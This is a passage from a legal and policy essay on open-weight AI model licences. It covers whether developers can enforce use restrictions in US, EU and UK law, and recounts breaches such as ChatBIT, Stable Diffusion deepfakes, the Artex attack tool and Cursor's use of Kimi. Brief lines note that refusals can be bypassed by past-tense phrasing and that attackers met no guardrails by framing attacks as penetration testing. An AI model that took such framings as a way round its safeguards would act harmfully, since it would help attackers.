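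Google's announcement is about making the model easier to adopt. Google doesn't claim that the restrictions had failed to prevent misuse, or that they had succeeded and were no longer needed. Meta also cites access as its reason for Muse Spark Open. It wants everyone to have the best models and the freedom to run them at home, but that is a reason to publish weights under almost any licence.

Commentators put more weight on competition. In April 2025, Willison thought Llama's licence was becoming a liability because developers could now choose Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen instead, and the licence was "just limiting enough" for them to do so. By July he considered the best open-weight models to be Chinese, and most of those he listed had Apache or MIT licences. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the new model's "clean" licence as an improvement on Llama's.

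Competitive pressure continued into the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. A developer facing that competition has good reason to remove anything that might put users off. But Google was already competing with permissively licensed models when it released Gemma 3 under its old terms, so competition doesn't fully explain why it waited until 2026 to change them.

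Meta may also have wanted to avoid legal friction. Futurum Group argues that it chose Apache 2.0 for device makers and software vendors, because they won't build a product on a licence with conditions. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* also describes businesses as a likely audience, since many want to run models locally to keep control of their data. Neither explanation comes from Meta, but both are plausible for a model like Glimmer.

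Futurum Group's point about revenue may also explain why Meta treated its two open-weight models differently. Meta gave up little income by publishing Glimmer, in its view, because customers were unlikely to pay Meta for a model of that size when Gemma, Qwen and Mistral offered similar ones. Muse Spark Open is much more capable, and a cloud company could compete with Meta's own service by selling access to it. Meta kept the weights of its even more advanced Muse Wonder private, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

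Moonshot faces the same problem with less computing power of its own. Interconnected infers that the company needs other hosts to meet demand for K3 and wants a share of what they earn. The arrangement could leave it with less protection from American regulators. Courts might treat a free download as a transfer of information that the US government has little power to block. But a contract between Moonshot and an American host is plainly a business transaction, which the government could forbid by placing Moonshot on a sanctions list.

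## Could a developer enforce the clauses in court?

A developer that sued over a use restriction would rely mainly on copyright or contract. Copyright is the more powerful claim because it binds people who never agreed to the terms, but it may not protect model weights. A contract is easier to prove against someone who clicked "I Accept", though the developer may have lost no money, and US copyright law may override the contract. No developer appears to have brought such a case, so lawyers must reason from disputes about software, databases and websites.

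### Copyright needs a protected work

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt a work. A programmer who publishes code under an open-source licence keeps that right and gives everyone else permission to copy the code on certain conditions. Anyone who ignores the conditions is copying without permission, which infringes the copyright. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), holding that the terms of an open-source licence were "enforceable copyright conditions". The programmer has to show that they own the copyright and that the other person copied the code outside the permission, but not that the person agreed to the licence.

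Courts treat some licence terms as conditions and others as covenants, which are separate promises. Breaking a covenant leads only to a contract claim. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a copyright claim requires a connection between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Google's rule that distributors of Gemma must pass on a copy of its terms is connected to the right of distribution. A ban on harassment has a much weaker connection, since harassing somebody isn't a way of copying a model. BigCode makes compliance with its restrictions a condition of the licence, but a court might not treat it as one. A developer that owns the copyright in its weights could therefore be unable to use it against harassment.

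Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers own a copyright in model weights at all, because US copyright requires a human author. In its 2023 guidance on AI-generated works, the US Copyright Office compared prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist. The result has no human author because the machine determines how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Meta's engineers choose the data and the method, but the training process sets the billions of weights, and no engineer decides that a particular one should be 0.1 rather than 0.2.

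They also argue that weights are functional, and that a file of weights is only a method of operation. US copyright doesn't cover a process, system or method of operation, however it is written down, and courts have consistently refused to protect the purely functional parts of software.

A developer's best reply is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though few people can read it. An appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying object code infringes copyright, and people who download Llama also copy the whole file exactly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation, made by a program called a compiler, of source code that somebody wrote by hand, while weights have no human-written original.

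The developer could look for copyright elsewhere in the model. It might argue that the weights are a compilation of the training data, but copyright in a compilation requires some creativity in selecting the material, and gathering whatever is available on the internet is hardly creative. It might also train the model to memorise texts the developer had written, then claim copyright in those. That would commit the developer to the view that models store copies of their training data, which is what authors and publishers allege when they sue AI companies. Copyright probably does protect the software released with the weights, but users can run the weights with other software.

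Those lawsuits are not about who owns the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the wording of the Copyright Act doesn't settle whether a model counts as a copy of the works it was trained on. If a court found a copy of a novel inside Llama, the novelist might have a claim against Meta, but that wouldn't give Meta a claim against people who misuse Llama.

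Other scholars are less sure that weights lack protection. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether trainers' choices of data, algorithms and parameters are enough to make them authors. In *From Software to Models*, Beldiman (2026) seriously doubts that copyright covers trained models, and therefore that ordinary open-source licences applied to them are valid. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent. It also considers copyright unlikely, but cites Henderson and Lemley for that point, so it adds little independent support. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the main federal intellectual property statutes don't define "model weights".

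Most of this opinion holds that copyright does not protect model weights, so a developer would take a considerable risk by relying on copyright. The doubt matters much less for a model under Apache 2.0, such as Gemma 4. If copyright doesn't protect Gemma 4, its users don't need most of the permission that Google gave them. But without copyright, a developer with a restrictive licence loses its only claim against people who never accepted the terms.

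### Did the user agree?

A contract claim doesn't require a copyright. The developer must prove that the user agreed to the terms and broke one of them. If it wants compensation, it must also prove that the breach caused it a loss.

US courts look at how a website obtained the user's agreement. They enforce "clickwrap" terms, which the user has to accept by clicking. They generally don't enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are posted somewhere on the site and which users supposedly accept just by using it. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit placed a third kind between the two, in which a notice beside a button says that users accept the terms by continuing. Most courts ask whether the site gave reasonable notice through a conspicuous link.

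US courts treat linked terms of use as contracts even if the user hasn't read them. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 0.2% of internet users opened the terms.

Meta and Stability AI require a click before people can download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages. Someone who gets Llama there has probably agreed to the licence and the acceptable use policy it incorporates. Later changes to the policy are harder to enforce. Newman and Sawicki studied 86 generative AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority of providers reserved the right to change their terms at any time. A hosted provider can show customers the new terms when they next log in. But if someone downloaded Gemma in 2024 and never returned to the site, Google would struggle to prove that they had agreed to a prohibition added in 2025.

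Meta's licence also treats use of the model as acceptance. This resembles browsewrap and is unlikely to bind a person who had no notice of the licence. Many people get no notice because, as Henderson and Lemley observe, users regularly re-upload models with the terms altered or missing. The blog tianpan.co (2026) reports a study of a major model hub in which more than 90% of model cards, the pages that describe each model, lacked the licence text and required notices. Some of those models may have had the text in a separate file, but a person who reads only the card would not see it.

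### Can a contract follow the model?

A contract binds only the people who made it. In the earlier example, B left Meta's licence out of a modified version of Llama, which C then downloaded and used to threaten a former colleague. The licence says that using Llama counts as agreeing to its terms, but that can't bind C, who never saw it.

Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on a physical object or a piece of software against whoever acquires it next. Henderson and Lemley point out that courts disfavour such restrictions, and that the restrictions normally attach to some kind of property. If the developer has no copyright in the weights and the new holder's copy is stored on their own disk, it is hard to say what property of the developer's the restriction would attach to.

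Google's flow-down clause for older Gemma models seems designed for this problem. If B complies with it, C has a contract with B, but B may have no interest in suing. To sue C under that contract, Google would have to argue that the contract was also meant to benefit Google and that Google can enforce it.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, made a similar argument in *SFC v. Vizio*. It sued a television maker under contract law, claiming that an open-source licence was meant to benefit those who received the software. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024) describes the case as a departure from decades of enforcement through copyright. If courts accept the argument, it could help developers whose weights have no copyright. It might also help people like C's former colleague, if a licence made clear that it was meant to protect them.

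None of this helps the developer if B leaves out the restrictions. The developer then has a contract claim against B, for distributing the model without them, but not against C.

### What has the developer lost?

Courts usually award damages for breach of contract to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. This works for commercial terms such as Stability AI's licence fee, where the developer's loss is the unpaid fee. It doesn't suit a ban on harassment, because the victim suffers the harm, not the developer. A reader commenting on SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions"* makes this point and suggests that damages for breaking an acceptable use policy are likely to be zero.

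The developer might claim that the misuse damaged its reputation. It would have to show that the bad publicity cost it money, and that both sides could have foreseen such a loss when they made the contract. The social media company X failed on the second point when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected posts from the site and published critical reports. X said it had lost advertisers, but the court held that nobody could have foreseen those losses when the parties agreed to the terms in 2019, as Rub recounts in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. Rub thinks a company could probably solve this problem by warning users in its terms that such losses are possible. An AI developer could do the same, but would still need to trace the bad publicity to one user's breach.

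The Llama licence's clause on third-party claims gives Meta a somewhat better case, but only if a victim sues Meta and the user has enough money to pay.

The developer could instead ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the forbidden use. It wouldn't need to put a figure on the harm, but courts normally require the claimant to show that it would itself suffer harm that money can't repair. That may also be difficult for a company when someone uses its model to harass a stranger. This is a serious weakness in suing for breach of contract, because it remains even if the user clicked to accept the terms and plainly broke them.

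### Does copyright law override the contract?

In the United States, state law mostly governs contracts, while federal law governs copyright. Federal law can displace a state-law claim, which is called preemption. The Copyright Act expressly preempts state-law rights that are "equivalent" to a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Congress decided which works people may copy freely, and a company shouldn't be able to undo that decision by posting terms on a website.

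Preemption is still a problem for the developer when weights have no copyright. Courts have often held that federal copyright law preempts state-law claims over uncopyrightable material, because otherwise states could protect what Congress had left unprotected. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), however, the Eleventh Circuit held that a state-law claim over ideas was not preempted, because ideas fall outside the subject matter of copyright. Henderson and Lemley consider the ruling mistaken, but a developer could still cite it against a user who argues that weights are only an unprotectable process.

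Most courts decide whether a claim is equivalent to copyright by looking for an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. They disagree on whether the user's agreement counts as one.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that prohibited commercial use of the database it came with. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that "a simple two-party contract" isn't equivalent to copyright, because a contract restricts only the people who agree to it, while copyright restricts everyone. Under this approach, copyright law almost never overrides a contract. Many courts have followed it, and a developer suing in one of them over a use restriction would probably survive a challenge based on the Copyright Act's express preemption clause.

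The Second Circuit took the opposite approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website where fans transcribed song lyrics, and alleged that Google had copied the transcriptions into its search results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service, which banned copying. The court held that Genius was trying to protect a right "coextensive with an exclusive right already safeguarded by" the Copyright Act. Perkins Coie, a law firm, calls this the minority approach and notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, which left the circuits divided.

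William Alsup, a federal judge in California, avoided the question of equivalence in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) by applying conflict preemption, which bars state-law claims that get in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve. Bright Data had collected public posts from X and sold the data. X didn't own the posts and based its claims on its terms of use. Skadden (2024) reports that Alsup acknowledged most earlier cases had focused on express preemption, but considered conflict preemption better for analysing contracts.

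Alsup found that X was building a private copyright system through "a massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning standard terms that users can't negotiate. X would have kept other people from using posts it didn't own, even when copyright law permitted it as fair use. X wanted to be paid for the data, which is close to the aim of copyright. Alsup distinguished this from a negotiated agreement between sophisticated parties, and from state laws that protect privacy.

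This reasoning could apply to licences for model weights, which also impose standard terms on very large numbers of people over something the developer may not own. Rub, who supports the ruling, doubts that it settles the question. The Ninth Circuit has tended to follow *ProCD* on express preemption, and in another long dispute over scraping (the automated copying of data from websites), LinkedIn won by enforcing its user agreement. The Ninth Circuit's position matters particularly for Meta's Llama licence and Google's Gemma terms, which both specify California law and courts.

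A more recent ruling in California favours contract claims. Reddit sued Anthropic in state court in 2025 for allegedly scraping its site to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). She found that Reddit's restriction on scraping for commercial use imposed obligations beyond those of copyright law, which supplied the extra element.

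An AI developer could argue by analogy that a ban on using its model for fraud also concerns more than copying. But Reddit alleged that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards, and Loeb & Loeb (2026) point out that Reddit's agreement also covered conduct that impairs its technical infrastructure. Someone who runs Llama at home does not burden Meta's servers.

Even after the ruling, Anthropic may still be able to argue ordinary preemption as a defence in the state court. In its motion to have the case sent back, Reddit (2026) distinguished that defence from "complete" preemption, which determines whether a case belongs in federal court.

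### Why a ban on fraud may fare better than a ban on competing

Some developers forbid people to use a model's outputs to train a rival. Llama 2's licence did, though Meta dropped the ban in Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley think courts are more likely to strike down these terms than use restrictions. A ban on training rivals controls who may copy outputs and build new works from them, which is very close to what Genius tried to do with lyrics. Such terms may also break antitrust law or public policy. If the developer relied on copyright, the defendant could plead copyright misuse. That defence succeeded in *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), where the licence banned competition for 99 years.

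Use restrictions often protect interests that have little to do with copying. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and people's control of their likeness, while a ban on malicious code protects public safety. Henderson and Lemley draw on a case in which surfers sued the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch for using a photograph of them in its advertising. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Abercrombie had gone well beyond republishing the photograph by naming the surfers and selling shirts like those they wore in it. A developer could similarly argue that it objects to what the user did with the model, not to the copying involved in running it.

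Henderson and Lemley illustrate this with a hypothetical group that uses ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign. OpenAI doesn't own the posts the group copies into ChatGPT or the replies it copies out, which favours preemption. But OpenAI's complaint would be about deception and the resulting harm to the company. They expect policy to weigh heavily in such a case and think it should, because there are strong reasons to enforce a ban on deceiving people. They still think use restrictions could face a serious challenge if other courts adopt Alsup's approach.

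On this reasoning, a court could enforce some clauses in a licence and not others. Meta's bans on fraud and harassment have a good chance of being upheld because they concern the user's purpose and the effect on other people. The clause against removing safety measures is more open to challenge if it covers retraining, because it then controls how people modify the model, and copyright reserves the right of adaptation to the owner. NVIDIA's guardrail clause has the same weakness. A developer would have to persuade the court that such a clause exists to protect the public and not to control modified versions. Rules about naming modified models are even closer to copyright.

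Commercial terms have a different advantage, because courts are less inclined to find express preemption when a contract includes a promise to pay. A company that agreed to pay Stability AI for a licence would therefore find it hard to avoid paying by arguing express preemption. But Alsup counted X's wish to be paid against the company, so a promise to pay may not help a developer under conflict preemption.

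A developer with a good legal argument may still not want to go to court, because either winning or losing could hurt it. AI companies train their models on websites whose terms often forbid scraping. If Meta persuaded a court to enforce standard terms over material Meta doesn't own, website owners could cite the ruling against Meta. A loss could set a precedent that weakens the terms on all of Meta's other products.

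### Hacking laws and anti-circumvention law

A developer might try two federal statutes on bypassing technical barriers, but both are a poor fit for weights it has given away.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from bypassing technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. It also prohibits making tools designed mainly to defeat measures that protect a copyright owner's rights. Publishing a model's weights usually removes any barrier to access. If the developer uses a download gate, the ban on bypassing access controls applies only if the gate controls access to a copyrighted work.

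The developer could argue that the model's trained refusals are an access control protected by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Henderson and Lemley reply that refusals limit what a model will write but don't stop anyone from reaching a copyrighted work. Users can also get past refusals by accident, for example by putting a request in the past tense or customising the model for an ordinary task. The Copyright Office similarly concluded in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails isn't circumvention under the Act.

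DMCA claims have become common in lawsuits about scraping, including suits by video creators against Nvidia, Snap and Meta. ZwillGen's *Alternative Data* describes a Second Circuit appeal that may clarify how strong those claims are. The creators allege that the defendants bypassed barriers on YouTube. Downloaded weights have no such barrier, and a victory for the creators would not change that.

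The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access". Some courts used to apply the second phrase to people who broke a website's terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access only if they enter a part of the system that is closed to them, not if they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

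Some scholars have argued that defeating a model's safeguards could still count as breaking in, because the user reaches a part of the model that was closed before. Henderson and Lemley find this argument strained. The developer has handed over all the weights, including those that produce the unwanted answers. Users also normally run the weights on their own computers, so it is odd to say they have broken into anything.

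State tort law gives the developer little more help. In California, for example, trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property) requires harm to the property itself, and a person who runs a downloaded model doesn't touch the developer's servers. Trade secret law doesn't protect information that the developer has published.

### Three defendants

Suppose the electric company in Burlington uses Llama to help run the grid. An employee with authority to bind the company clicked "I Accept" on the official download page, so Meta can identify the company and prove the agreement. Because the restriction concerns public safety, it has a fair chance of surviving preemption. This is about as good a case as a developer could hope for. Yet if the grid runs smoothly, Meta has lost nothing, and it may struggle to get even an injunction. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law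 firm's guide for businesses, treats the licence as the first legal issue to examine before adopting an open-weight model. A cautious company may follow the rule to avoid a dispute, even if Meta would get little from a lawsuit.

A scammer might download Llama from the same page under a false name and use it to write phishing emails. The click would probably still count as accepting the licence, and a court would readily enforce a ban on fraud. But Meta would struggle to find the scammer. It could ask a court to order the site to disclose its account records, but these may contain only a false name and a disposable email address. Meta would also need evidence that Llama wrote the emails. Even if it won, a scammer abroad may ignore an American judgment.

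C, who received the re-uploaded copy, may be easy to find if the former colleague recognises who sent the threats. But C never clicked anything or saw Meta's terms, so there is probably no contract, and without copyright in the weights Meta has no other good claim. If B had included the licence in the upload, Meta could argue that C had notice of the terms, though a file that C never opened is weak evidence of agreement. Meta could sue B for leaving the licence out, but it would have to show that the omission caused it some loss, and the suit would do little to stop C. The former colleague and the police can still act against C under the ordinary law on threats.

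### Would Europe be different?

European copyright law presents similar obstacles. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, accepts that one could argue weights have a human author because somebody has overall control of the training. The functional nature of weights seems harder to overcome, since the EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function isn't original. The court also held in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that copyright doesn't protect a program's functionality or the format of its data files, and The Leaflet applies that ruling to weights.

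The EU has a separate database right, which the United States lacks. An owner who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part of them. The right lasts 15 years. Sousa e Silva argues that a file of weights could qualify as a collection of independent values that users can access individually. If so, the right would also cover a fine-tuned version that kept a substantial part of the original weights.

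The main difficulty is the kind of investment required. The Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material but not on creating it, and training seems to create the weights. Sousa e Silva answers that training can be seen as organising information that already exists in the data. Courts don't have to accept that description, and it is hard to reconcile with the usual account of training, in which the weights' final values don't exist until training produces them.

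If the argument succeeded, it would matter most for people like C. The database right doesn't depend on agreement, so a developer could use it against someone who received a re-uploaded copy, as it could with copyright. But only individuals and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so it might help Mistral, which is French, but not an American company such as Meta.

Meta refuses to license its multimodal Llama models to EU companies, but this refusal has legal force only if they need Meta's permission to use the models. A hospital in Lyon that clicked to accept the licence may have made a binding promise. If it instead got the model from a re-upload, Meta would first have to show that it owned some right in the weights.

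British law may offer developers another route to owning a model's weights. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author. Chambers notes that US law has no such concept. A developer could argue that it made the arrangements for training, but it would still have to persuade a court that a file of numbers is an original literary work or another kind of work the rule covers.

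A developer suing under foreign law might avoid American preemption, which SpicyIP considers irrelevant in India. But the developer would still have to prove that the defendant agreed to the licence and that the breach caused a loss. An American company that has chosen California law in its licence also can't easily ask a court to apply another country's law.

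## What has happened when the clauses were broken?

People have broken use restrictions openly, and developers have rarely done more than object. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no developer had sought damages or an injunction over a violation of its terms. The only enforcement they found was some suspended accounts on hosted services.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described building a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) identifies the underlying model as the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The researchers fine-tuned it to process intelligence and supply information for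 operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

Meta's terms prohibit using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", which plainly covers ChatBIT. The breach became known because the researchers published their work. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of People's Liberation Army experts systematically trying to use open models for military purposes.

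When Reuters asked about the paper, Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy" and that it took measures to prevent misuse. Pomfret and Pang don't report that Meta terminated the researchers' licence or told them to delete the model. The researchers, their institutions and China's Defence Ministry didn't answer Reuters, so outsiders can't tell whether the work stopped.

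Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with ChatBIT. They had used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Pineau called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words and parts of words) used to train most language models. The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone who fine-tunes Llama starts with a model that Meta has already trained on roughly that much text. But Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper didn't specify whether anyone had put it into service, so the case is poor evidence of harm, though it is good evidence of a breach.

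There were other examples besides ChatBIT. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the United States has designated as linked to the PLA, wrote that they had used Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and help the police make decisions. Because policing isn't a military use, Meta would have needed a different clause to object to it.

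Meta had cited the same policy a few months before the ChatBIT paper appeared. In early 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether open models could reduce fairness in areas such as health care and criminal justice. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta pointed in response to its guides for developers and to the high-risk uses that the Llama 2 policy prohibits. Meta thus used the policy to offer reassurance before it was breached, and later to express disapproval of the breach. A July 2025 commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still called enforcement of the military ban "a challenge".

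### Sexual images made with Stable Diffusion

Henderson and Lemley consider image generators a perfect test case for enforcement. People have regularly modified openly available generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and almost all models like Stable Diffusion have terms that prohibit this.

The Stable Diffusion 2 licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". It also forbids generating or spreading verifiably false information to harm people, and exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and sends it round the school has almost certainly broken the first rule. It is less clear whether someone who makes the picture but shows it to nobody has harassed anyone.

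Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuit against anyone who used the model in this way. On 14 August 2024, however, the San Francisco City Attorney sued Sol Ecom, Inc. and other website owners in a California court, seeking an injunction and civil penalties. The complaint describes how people had modified open-source models to create such images.

The City Attorney relied on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices, so the city didn't have to own the model, show that the defendants had accepted a licence, or prove that it had lost money. All of these could be obstacles if a developer sued. The defendants were also easier to find than most people who misuse a model, such as someone who makes the same images at home, because they ran websites that had to attract visitors.

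Prosecutors have also brought criminal cases against people who used AI to create sexual images of children. Like the city, they could act regardless of the licence's terms.

The developers did not sue, and Henderson and Lemley think doubt about whether the terms are enforceable is a bigger obstacle than cost. They accept that lawsuits would be expensive but doubt that this explains much, because some of the companies are among the largest in the world, lawyers might take the worst cases for free, and a court could award legal fees to the winner. A developer may also be reluctant to publicise what people have done with its model, though this is harder to establish.

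Developers have been cautious about enforcing even the terms that protect their own business. In January 2025, similarities between the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 led to accusations that DeepSeek had trained its model on OpenAI's outputs, which OpenAI's terms forbid. A member of the US Federal Trade Commission called this unfair competition. OpenAI had a direct commercial interest and could easily afford to sue, but Henderson and Lemley, writing shortly afterwards, knew of no attempt to enforce the terms in court.

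### Cyberattacks with open models

Misuse of an open-weight model doesn't always break its licence. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the spread of software that directs AI agents through the stages of an attack, and to the supply of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without permission.

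The most prominent of these attack programs is Artex, which a Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, released in August 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that it can work with any language model, including hosted ones such as Claude. The FBI found that most of the attacker-controlled installations it analysed used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. It said this was because the models are capable, cost relatively little, and showed no observable guardrails when the attackers presented the work as penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

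Whether these attackers broke any terms depends on how they accessed the model. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 models under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use, and NVIDIA's compressed version of V4-Flash has the same licence. Someone who downloads any of these weights and uses them to break into a bank commits a crime but does not breach the licence. If the same person uses DeepSeek's own API, separate terms of service apply and DeepSeek can close the account.

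Greig's account of the FBI alert doesn't distinguish between hosted and open models. Some attackers certainly used hosted models, because Amazon found groups linked to China stealing credentials for AI services and using them to pay for further attacks. A provider can cancel a stolen credential once it notices the theft. The NCSC's mention of open models suggests that others ran the weights themselves, or rented them from a host that did little to check its customers. Neither Martin nor Greig reports that any developer invoked a licence.

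If the attackers had used Llama 4 instead, they would have broken Meta's ban on malicious code, but Meta could probably have done little about it. The investigators learned which models the attackers preferred by examining the attackers' own installations. They had some luck, because more careful attackers would have hidden their control panels. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the public internet.

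Li said in October that malicious actors had abused Artex, but denied responsibility for their crimes. Li eventually removed the program from GitHub, though the FBI says it continues to spread through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition.

### The missing credit for Kimi

A dispute over a commercial term went differently. On 19 March 2026 the programming-software company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 to more than a million daily users, without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot AI had published. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes K2.5's licence as a modified MIT licence that requires large commercial users to credit the model.

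A developer named Fynn found within hours that Cursor's Composer 2 was a version of Kimi, because one of Cursor's requests contained the model's identifier. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn had sent the requests through a proxy, a program that passes on internet traffic and lets its owner read it.

Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger soon admitted that it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi in the announcement, and the company said it had trained the model further, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot supported this account, saying that Cursor had used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

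Cursor may not have breached the licence. A partnership agreement could have replaced the public terms, including the duty to give credit, and Yuskeselieva leaves the question open. Sanger's apology also concerned a blog post, whereas Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required large companies to display the model's name in the product. Moonshot didn't pursue the matter; it had a business relationship to protect and had just received a lot of free publicity.

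Still, the public criticism led to a correction, and no complaint about a use restriction is known to have done the same. Cursor is a well-known company whose customers and investors care about its reputation, and it could easily put the matter right by naming Kimi. An anonymous harasser has no reputation to protect, and a military institute could correct its breach only by giving up the project.

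Even in this case, someone outside both companies had to discover the problem, and Cursor could easily have hidden which model it was using by having its software call the model by an internal name. Fynn's proxy would then have shown only that name.

### Why breaches are hard to detect

All these cases became public because somebody left evidence in the open: a published paper, a website, an exposed control panel or a readable identifier. The known breaches are therefore a poor sample of all breaches. They overrepresent researchers and businesses, who want to attract readers or customers, and probably underrepresent people who use a model privately to harass or defraud someone.

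The main reason is the lack of logs, since people run downloaded weights, as UK AISI puts it, "on private systems beyond monitoring".

McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking whether people obey use restrictions as "severely lacking". Open-source projects find licence violations through automated code scans, manual review or community reports. A scanner can find licensed code in a program, but it is much less useful for establishing what the program's owner does with it, which is what a use restriction covers. McDuff and colleagues add that a large company may have the resources to track its model, while academics and small organisations may struggle.

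California's AI Transparency Act makes enforcing one kind of licence term a legal duty. The providers it covers must require licensees to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. Henderson and Lemley explain that a provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled this ability, so enforcement still depends on the provider detecting the breach.

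### How licence terms disappear

Modified copies make detection harder, because people can rename a model and omit its origin. The licence often gets lost at the same time. Yuskeselieva summarises a February 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, who followed 124,278 supply chains across Hugging Face and GitHub, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. The audit covered datasets and models labelled with permissive licences, which still require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice.

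| What Jewitt and colleagues checked | Share |
|---|---|
| Models without the required licence text | 95.8% |
| Models with both the licence text and a copyright notice | 3.2% |
| Models that kept the notices of the datasets behind them | 27.59% |
| Applications that kept the notices of the models inside them | 5.75% |

The last two rows count only cases where the dataset or model had proper notices to begin with. Most people who publish these models do attach a licence label, so the missing text may be due more to carelessness than to concealment. Site design also seems to matter. Yuskeselieva reports that 74.2% of applications on GitHub complied. Programmers there usually put a licence file in a project's main folder. On Hugging Face, where they usually pick a label for the model's page, the rate was in single digits.

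These figures concern permissive licences, so they don't show directly how often use restrictions disappear. Another study by Jewitt and colleagues found that in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the restrictive clauses of the model's licence disappeared entirely. Those clauses may include conditions other than use restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. Still, the result suggests that users like B in the earlier example, who uploaded a modified Llama without Meta's licence, are common.

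Some of the loss may be unintentional. Yuskeselieva suggests that developers may not know what counts as redistribution when they fine-tune or compress a model and publish it under a new name. The 35.5% means that the next person in the chain might never have learned that a restriction existed, not that these developers misused the models. A breach by someone unaware of the restriction is more likely to be accidental, and a contract with them is harder to prove.

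Cloud hosting also keeps the terms out of view. A host's customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers, but never the folder with the licence in it. The marketplace OpenRouter, which Yuskeselieva says has more than five million users, adds another company between the customer and the model. Cursor's users didn't even know which model they were using. The host knows which model it is running, and a determined customer can often look up the licence, but nothing in the ordinary use of the service prompts anyone to do so.

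### Fingerprints, watermarks and public complaints

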